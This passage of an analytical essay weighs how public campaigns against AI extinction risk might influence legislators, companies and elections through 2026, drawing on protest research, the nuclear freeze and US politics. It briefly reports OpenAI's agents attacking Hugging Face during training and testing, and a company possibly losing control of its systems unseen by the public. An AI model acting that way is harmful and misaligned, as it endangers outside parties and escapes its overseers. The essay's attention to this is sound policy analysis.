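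Sales and views measure how many people a work reached, not whether it changed their minds. The climate researcher Anthony Leiserowitz studied the effect of the 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. People who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, though they may have been more worried beforehand. But only about a tenth of American adults went to see it, and national opinion didn't move. A film about extinction from AI would face the same problem unless it was an enormous hit or its audience included people with unusual influence.

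### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit that began its campaign in Britain, appeals directly to politicians rather than to the public. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, explain the danger of extinction in person and ask them to sign a statement. Legislators who sign can then see that colleagues from other parties agree, which makes it easier for them to call for debates and propose laws.

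ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that in little more than a year the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians, won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers, and prompted two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), put the totals at 279 lawmakers and over 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign in Britain, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

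By May, ControlAI had the support of 125 British legislators after more than 160 meetings. This is an impressive rate, although legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Of the 125, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, about 6% of the more than 1,400 members of its two houses, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures.

ControlAI assumes that legislators have failed to act mainly because nobody has explained the danger to them. That seems partly true, since so many signed after one conversation, but a politician risks very little by signing. ControlAI has also drafted a bill to prevent superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Legislators would need some reason to think their voters wanted a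 ban before they voted for one that AI companies opposed, but most voters rank AI well below other issues. Britain also couldn't stop American or Chinese companies by itself, which is why ControlAI is expanding in the United States and plans to work in every G7 country.

### Protest and civil disobedience

PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations and lobbies for an international pause. In August 2025, it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety reporting. StopAI, in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and blocks the doors of AI companies. Its members accept arrest and hope to argue in court that the danger justified breaking the law.

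In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Two other men held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Hunger strikers hope that people will ask why they are willing to suffer, and that the company will be embarrassed to stay silent. The strikes got news coverage, but neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

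One of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi, then organised a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. The protesters wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did. Transformer puts the turnout at between a few dozen people and a couple of hundred, "mostly men, very earnest". Three months later, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. This was close to what the protesters asked for, but there is no evidence that they caused it.

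Supporters of disruptive protest often say that radicals make moderates look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people, who read about imaginary animal rights or climate movements. They supported a moderate group more when its movement also included a group that used tactics such as property destruction. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, although the description of them was identical. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics didn't have this effect.

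Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's main ring road for several days in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. But they didn't become noticeably more supportive of the climate policies both groups wanted.

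Radicals can also damage a cause. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with protesters who blocked traffic or vandalised property, and supported their movement less as a result. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent American civil rights protests in the 1960s seem to have moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones seem to have moved them towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

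These findings are compatible, because a disruptive group can make itself unpopular while helping a milder group. But the milder group benefits only if people have heard of both and see them as different. Just Stop Oil was famous in Britain, and Friends of the Earth had existed for 50 years. Most Americans probably couldn't name one group that campaigns against extinction from AI, so they might judge the whole cause by whichever group made the news.

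Violence makes this risk much more serious. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack "and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Some people on social media were delighted by the attack.

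Transformer argues that such attacks may be a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a movement that gives frightened people something useful to do. It notes that decades of climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives. This is a reasonable argument for organising, though one suspect's motives can't show whether belonging to a larger movement would have restrained him. Leaders' language also matters. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words.

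### Coalitions on jobs, children and data centres

Very few people will march against superintelligence, but many will come to a meeting about a data centre next to their children's school. Sherman, who now runs the group GuardRail Now, wants advocates to "run full speed ahead" towards such people. He still cares most about extinction but thinks advocates have to take "side roads" to that subject.

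Gage describes a faction of "AI populists" who treat job loss, surveillance and deepfakes as serious problems and also as a way to recruit people for larger demands about power and wealth. Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing part of the coalition at Humans First, connects these harms to the larger demands by pointing to the companies. McCoy sees the harms as symptoms of a deeper problem, a group of billionaires whom nobody holds accountable. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post by a former campaign manager for New York mayor Zohran Mamdani, makes a similar case to safety advocates. It argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, so advocates should expect to fight the companies and should learn from people who have done it before.

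This strategy has the strongest election results. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states, went against the industry in the November 2026 elections. No campaign about extinction has won anything comparable at the polls.

But a town that blocks a data centre may only move it to another town. Even a national slowdown in construction would leave companies free to train more dangerous systems on their existing chips. Many residents would also be satisfied with cheaper electricity or a quieter site, and a company could make these concessions and keep working on superintelligence. Limits on data centres and limits on superintelligence would both cost companies money, but winning the first wouldn't necessarily help advocates win the second.

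Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that extinction would get lost among a popular movement's other concerns. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares' book, compares the advocates to people "summoning spirits" they cannot control. He thinks their best assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence.

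McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and organised groups will decide what is in them. If people worried about extinction don't join in, legislators will leave their concerns out. Many safety researchers tried a quieter approach for years, avoiding publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence, but the race still started. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes, common answers were that it was too theoretical and too insular.

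A mass movement also costs money. Vael Gates's November 2026 roundup of grassroots groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots work may be the most underfunded part of AI safety. The groups wrote most of the descriptions themselves and would benefit from donations, so their claims about their achievements need checking.

Message tests suggest opening with familiar harms, but an advocate who wants a treaty on superintelligence also has to convince people that superintelligence is dangerous. Otherwise, those who joined because they were worried about jobs or children may stop campaigning once those concerns are addressed.

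### A full halt or modest rules

ControlAI, MIRI and the signatories of the October 2025 statement want to prohibit superintelligence. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks that even holding AI progress at today's pace would be a win. Benton thinks people could build the technical means to do this but lack the political will, partly because outsiders can't see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".

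Benton therefore wants the public to demand that companies disclose how fast their systems are improving, report incidents and near misses, and let independent evaluators check their safety standards. Alarming reports could build support for stronger limits. Events in 2026 fit this theory fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face gave September's warnings much of their force, and people could discuss it only because it had become public.

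Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares will find this too slow. If the first failure by a superintelligence would kill everyone, reports about it will be no use. Legislators who pass a reporting law may also feel that they have dealt with AI and move on. Advocates of a halt sometimes answer that radical demands make smaller ones look moderate, but in the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands alone didn't help the moderates.

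Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has described the AI safety community as split between people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this framing counterproductive. The framing leaves little room for people who would prefer a treaty but are preparing for a world without one. A person can campaign for both a halt and incident reporting, as long as they don't tell legislators that reporting is enough.

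### Leaving the companies or staying

Coxon's resignation was the most widely seen protest by anyone in AI. A month later, on 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asking frontier AI staff to resign too. He admitted that he had spent years believing whatever let him continue the work. He acknowledged that employees have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

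Bengio also offered staff another place to work. He had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. A resignation is meant to move a skilled person from a dangerous project to a safer one and to show the public that someone who knows the technology is frightened. The obvious weakness is that a less careful person may take the job. Benton says that many safety researchers at the companies feel caught between letting that happen and taking part in "enormous harm".

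The most discussed case for staying is *Against SURA* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. He objects to the view that safety-minded staff, companies and countries should all stop even if their rivals carry on, which he labels "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He agrees that a global pause would be best but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be well ahead. His plan depends on some careful people staying at these companies. The companies could then agree to pause among themselves at the last moment, use their lead to do alignment research with very advanced AI, and release an aligned superintelligence just before their rivals catch up.

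How persuasive this is depends on how likely the careful companies are to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 50% if safety-minded staff stay and 40% if they leave. If they stay, the overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54%. A mass departure would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 28% to match that. But if the chances of survival without a pause are 10% if they stay and 5% if they leave, the departure would only have to raise the chance of a pause to about 15%. People who expect alignment to fail even at the best companies therefore have much more reason to leave.

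Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes the example's assumption that leaving makes things worse if there is no pause. He accepts that a pause may fail and that people should prepare for this, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of the strategy to improve the odds whether or not there is a pause, because public alarm also pressures companies to be careful. He adds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

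In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could announce that it had stopped work on more capable systems, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if no rival stopped. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff, and it could define the pause to suit its own teams without negotiating every detail with rivals. It would still have to decide how long to wait and what counted as a rival stopping. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 didn't test this, because OpenAI never made restarting depend on what its rivals did.

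In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the reasoning behind Alexander's plan amounts in practice to crude nationalism about AI, which holds that we are the good side and so should get there first. He tests the reasoning by asking what would happen if everyone behaved this way. Every company and country that trusted itself would speed up. In a reply that Ben Pace (2026) quotes and then criticises in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander points out that he would prefer that everyone agree on a pause, and wants the careful companies to agree on one if that fails. Buterin's test is still a serious problem for the plan, since the careful companies would have to race for years before stopping, and their rivals would see only the racing.

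*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the dispute as being over whether to persuade developers to stop or to make sure the most responsible ones lead. Some critics doubt that insiders can judge this fairly. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Connor Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation and supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety, has grown too close to the companies. Employees with shares and friends at a company have reasons to overestimate how much good they do by staying. But people who have left may also want to believe they were right to leave, and a company with no worried staff would have nobody to tell the public when something went wrong.

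### The case against sounding the alarm

Critics complain that campaigns reward the most frightening claims. After Coxon's resignation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that some of the most extreme views of the risk had reached the public because fear is the simplest story to tell. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that humanity has limited money, intelligence and anxiety, and that false alarms use them up. This is a good argument against careless claims, but it doesn't show that the alarm about AI is false. It also applies to careless reassurance, which could as easily lead people to stop worrying too soon.

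Failed predictions are a more practical problem. Companies have trained many systems far more powerful than GPT-4 since the 2023 letter, and humanity has not gone extinct. The letter didn't predict a catastrophe within six months, but many people will remember only a warning and then nothing happening. Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that he expected the most dramatic events of *AI 2027* to come somewhat later than in the scenario, and some newspapers treated this as a retreat. If everyone is still alive in 2031, Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade will also look like a failed prediction.

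An estimate of 10% can't fail in this way, since someone who gives it expects survival nine times out of ten. But for the same reason, survival can't prove it right. Advocates would have a better record if they also predicted smaller events that people could check within a year or two. *AI 2027* did this and correctly predicted that AI agents would soon speed up the companies' own research.

Warnings about AI can also advertise the companies that build it. Some of the industry's founders came from the community that first raised the alarm. Transformer quotes the researcher Daniel Filan, who compared this to learning that people very worried about climate change had started the largest oil companies. Advocates can make their warnings less useful as advertising by asking for measures that would cost the companies money. An investor might be impressed to hear that a model is dangerous, but much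 less so to hear that the government may forbid the company to train the next one.

Opponents of safety advocates also have funding. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes a wave of posts after Coxon's resignation that accused safety advocates of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist goals. Johnston found signs that people in the industry were promoting the posts. He also concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise the risks and deserve scrutiny.

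These accusations would do more harm if fear of extinction came to seem like a Democratic opinion, and liberals are already more worried than conservatives. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that advocates worry about this too much. He thinks adopting a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse. He cites right-wingers who said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him about surveillance cameras. He also favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

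A few anecdotes are weak support for this, and climate change is a discouraging example, since Republicans and Democrats were much closer on it in the 1990s than they are now. How much support from both parties matters depends on the goal. A state governed by one party can pass rules on incident reporting without the other's help. But a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so advocates who want an international halt will need many Republicans as well as Democrats.

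## Whether public concern changes what governments and companies do

Public concern lowers the risk of extinction only if enough people rank AI above other issues and organised groups turn their concern into specific demands. Legislators then have to pass a law that restricts whatever would have caused the catastrophe, and companies have to obey it.

Any of these steps can fail. Most Americans who think extinction is likely don't treat AI as a top issue, and a president can veto a bill they support. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and limited pollution only during them. A company might also obey a law that doesn't cover the danger. Under a law that only required testing before release, OpenAI's agents could still have attacked Hugging Face, because they did so during training and testing.

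Even a weak connection between public concern and policy could matter. Suppose public alarm makes a strict law 10 percentage points more likely, companies have an 80% chance of obeying the law, and obeying it would cut the risk of extinction from 40% to 20%. The alarm would then lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points (0.10 × 0.80 × 20), which in a world of eight billion people is an expected 128 million lives saved.

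Companies sometimes give in to public pressure without a law. In 1995 Shell dropped its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic after German drivers boycotted its petrol stations. People could boycott an AI company just as easily, but if they all moved to a rival, they would only change which company was ahead. The heads of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, which suggests they felt some pressure. But in July many of their staff had asked for help with a slowdown, and endorsing one required little of the companies.

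### When policy follows opinion

In 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of public opinion and policy. Researchers had found an effect of opinion in about three-quarters of the cases where they looked for one. The effect was stronger on issues people considered important, and it remained when researchers accounted for lobbying. In 2006, Burstein argued that such estimates were too high because researchers tend to study issues the public already cares about.

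The political scientists Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), they examined decades of government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. Governments tended to spend more on something when the public wanted more, especially if the issue was prominent. Once spending rose, people asked for less of an increase. In the simplest version of the model:

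R = P* − P

Suppose public demand for more of a policy is the gap between how much people want and how much they have. If people want AI rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10 and have rules at 2, a law that raises the strictness to 5 cuts that demand from five points to two. If preventing extinction requires a 9, the law has removed most of the public pressure while leaving the rules too weak. An alarming incident could increase the pressure again by making people want stricter rules.

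Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are more pessimistic about American democracy. In 2014 they published an analysis of 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on which changes were adopted. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. If that rate applied to AI, independent safety standards would more likely than not fail to be adopted, even though 86% of Americans support them.

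Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes count. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in 2017 that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. This weakens the claim that only the rich get what they want. But popular proposals still often fail, partly because so many people can block American legislation.

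Lobbyists do best on issues that voters ignore. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. The rules were technical and few voters took an interest in them, so politicians relied on managers' expertise and managers usually got what they wanted. Managers had less control over issues that angered the public, such as executive pay.

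Rules on frontier AI are at least as technical as rules on takeovers, and until September 2026 politicians had little reason to think that voters were paying attention. In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. When rules are technical and voters seem inattentive, a company's lobbyists can influence the details of a bill more than a poll showing that most people want one.

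### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent for a mass movement against extinction from AI. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. That year, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in nine approved it.

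The House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a nuclear freeze in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. The resolution wasn't binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in the autumn. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election. Most voters evidently liked the idea of a freeze but didn't choose a president on that basis.

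On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched. Surveys at the time don't support Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the film changed public opinion. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed the same people before and after it, found that the film made viewers think more about nuclear war but did much less to change which policies they supported. Most Americans already feared nuclear war and favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, so there were few people left for the film to persuade.

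The film may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner thinks they deserve a lot. Reagan first proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, soon after enormous protests in Europe. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also found that public activism had pushed American governments into arms talks several times during the Cold War. Others give the credit to Reagan's military build-up, or to Gorbachev. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years. In the autumn of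 1983 he had a disturbing briefing on American war plans and learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed the Soviet leadership. Beth Fischer, who dates his change of policy to those months, counts the film as one influence alongside these.

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so he can't explain why Reagan became more conciliatory over a year earlier. But there was no treaty until Gorbachev took power. The protests never won the freeze the movement wanted, though they probably made the American government more willing to negotiate. The agreement also depended on leaders in both countries who wanted one.

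Sanders has used this history to argue for a treaty on AI, saying that even Reagan was "smart enough to understand" that he had to negotiate with a communist. But Reagan believed nuclear war would be a catastrophe, whereas Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown.

### Washington after the September alarm

Coxon's warning reached Congress less than two months before an election. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that lawmakers had almost no time left to pass anything before the vote. Lawmakers also disagreed about what to do, and Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

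Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In June, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

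Sanders went much further. In the week after the companies endorsed a slowdown, he brought senators and experts together for a briefing on what Axios called AI's "extraordinary dangers". On 23 September, he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

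The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts would be hard to apply, because existing AI exceeds people at many cognitive tasks but not all, and nobody could safely test whether a system was able to destroy humanity. The new department would need a criterion it could measure in advance, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

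Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, including one who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. But Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans, who had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Like the freeze resolution, it was more useful for showing where politicians stood.

State governors acted faster. On 18 September Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and four days later Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Both are possible candidates for president in 2028, so they had reason to respond to sudden public alarm. Newsom's order is good evidence that public attention can change the timing of a policy. But California already had the law, so the order doesn't show that alarm could produce a new one.

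### AI in the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Anger about data centres helped them, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). However, the president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm election since the Second World War, and voters in 2026 were also thinking about prices and a war with Iran. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. None of this shows that fear of extinction won any votes.

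The AI industry had expected to influence these elections with money. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates, formed two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

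Both sides depended on people who profit from AI, so the contest wasn't simply between the industry and its critics. The safety side wasn't always outspent. By late June, it had spent nearly $28 million, compared with the other side's $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Over the whole campaign, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future, backed by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, in the Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the industry's donors did not get a friendlier candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that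 campaigns for AI safety rules, claims in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. A backlash against the attacks may have helped Bores, but so may Public First's advertising.

In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent the most on a close race in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican win his primary, but he lost in November (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

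Most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the results probably reflected the swing to the Democrats more than either network's views on AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, spending can influence politicians without deciding elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its super PACs. AI companies could gain power in the same way if legislators remember the $8.1 million spent against Bores but not who won the seat.

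### What the new Congress might do

After the election, Senate Democrats began to debate how to regulate AI quickly once they take control in January (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was acting "too slowly". In a letter published by Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for a select committee on AI, outside evaluation of models and a plan for regulation from the first day. He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them".

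Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint congressional committee, mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for harm caused by AI products (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In September he had wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules (Common Dreams, 2026, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). A candidate for majority leader now needed an AI policy, which is progress for people who want Congress to act. But extinction wasn't the main reason. Hickenlooper's letter also lists young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water, and Van Hollen cited recent cyberattacks.

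Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill also has to survive a presidential veto (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to vote against Trump. Londono sees these constraints as a chance for light rules that both sides can accept. A ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, but a law on testing or incident reporting might pass.

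### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, public alarm seems to have done more to create new institutions than to produce binding law. In November 2023, six months after the statement on extinction, Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The summit and the institute cost companies almost nothing, so ministers could create them without having to overcome industry opposition.

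The European Union has gone further with less public alarm. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice on how to comply lists loss of control as one of these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. In November 2025, after complaints from industry, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. European officials wrote rules about loss of control without the support of a mass movement, and they still lacked that support when companies asked for concessions.

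Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections, though they worry about unrest. The government already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, mainly to control what the chatbots say. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published a nonbinding framework that included the loss of human control among AI's risks. Officials and scientists have had more influence on these policies than any public campaign. An advocate who wants China to join a treaty will therefore probably have to persuade people in government. A campaign aimed at American voters can help only by changing what the United States offers.

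### How public pressure could misfire

Frightened voters may demand protection from the wrong thing. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German public wanted protection from nuclear accidents, and the government decided to close all the country's nuclear power stations by 2022. Power companies replaced some of the lost electricity by burning more coal, which caused air pollution, a less visible danger. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

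Local bans on data centres could be a similar mistake, because they don't restrict the most dangerous development. The German example partly supports McCoy's view that organised groups decide what goes into a law, since anti-nuclear groups had spent decades preparing the demand the government adopted. But it also shows that a well-organised movement can be wrong about which policy will save lives.

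Strict laws in one country could also send development elsewhere. If only the United States banned training advanced AI, companies might move staff and chips abroad, and Chinese developers would carry on. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would take cooperation with China. An American ban would still slow development for a while, because the leading companies are American and would struggle to replace their data centres quickly. The government could also limit chip exports and apply its law to American companies' foreign projects. These measures might give diplomats time to negotiate an agreement, but they would not replace one.

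A company that needs approval to release a model to the public could instead keep it for internal research, where outsiders might not see the danger and the model might do more to speed up the development of superintelligence. Laws can cover internal use too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The state still depends on companies to describe those risks honestly, so whistleblower protections also matter.

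A warning about a technology can even start a race to build it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American effort to build one first. In September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's warning, Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", which suggests that the term didn't frighten him. Leaders would have less reason to race if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would threaten its own builders. So it matters whether warnings convey that nobody could control the system or only that it would be powerful.

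Finally, pressure for a national law could leave people with weaker protection than they have now. Both the June and September drafts would have overridden state laws, and a Congress eager to show action might accept that in order to pass a national law. But the industry was already seeking an override before the public alarm. In July 2025, after state officials and child safety groups objected, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Public attention may help companies get a weak national law, but they would have found it easier to avoid any law without that attention.
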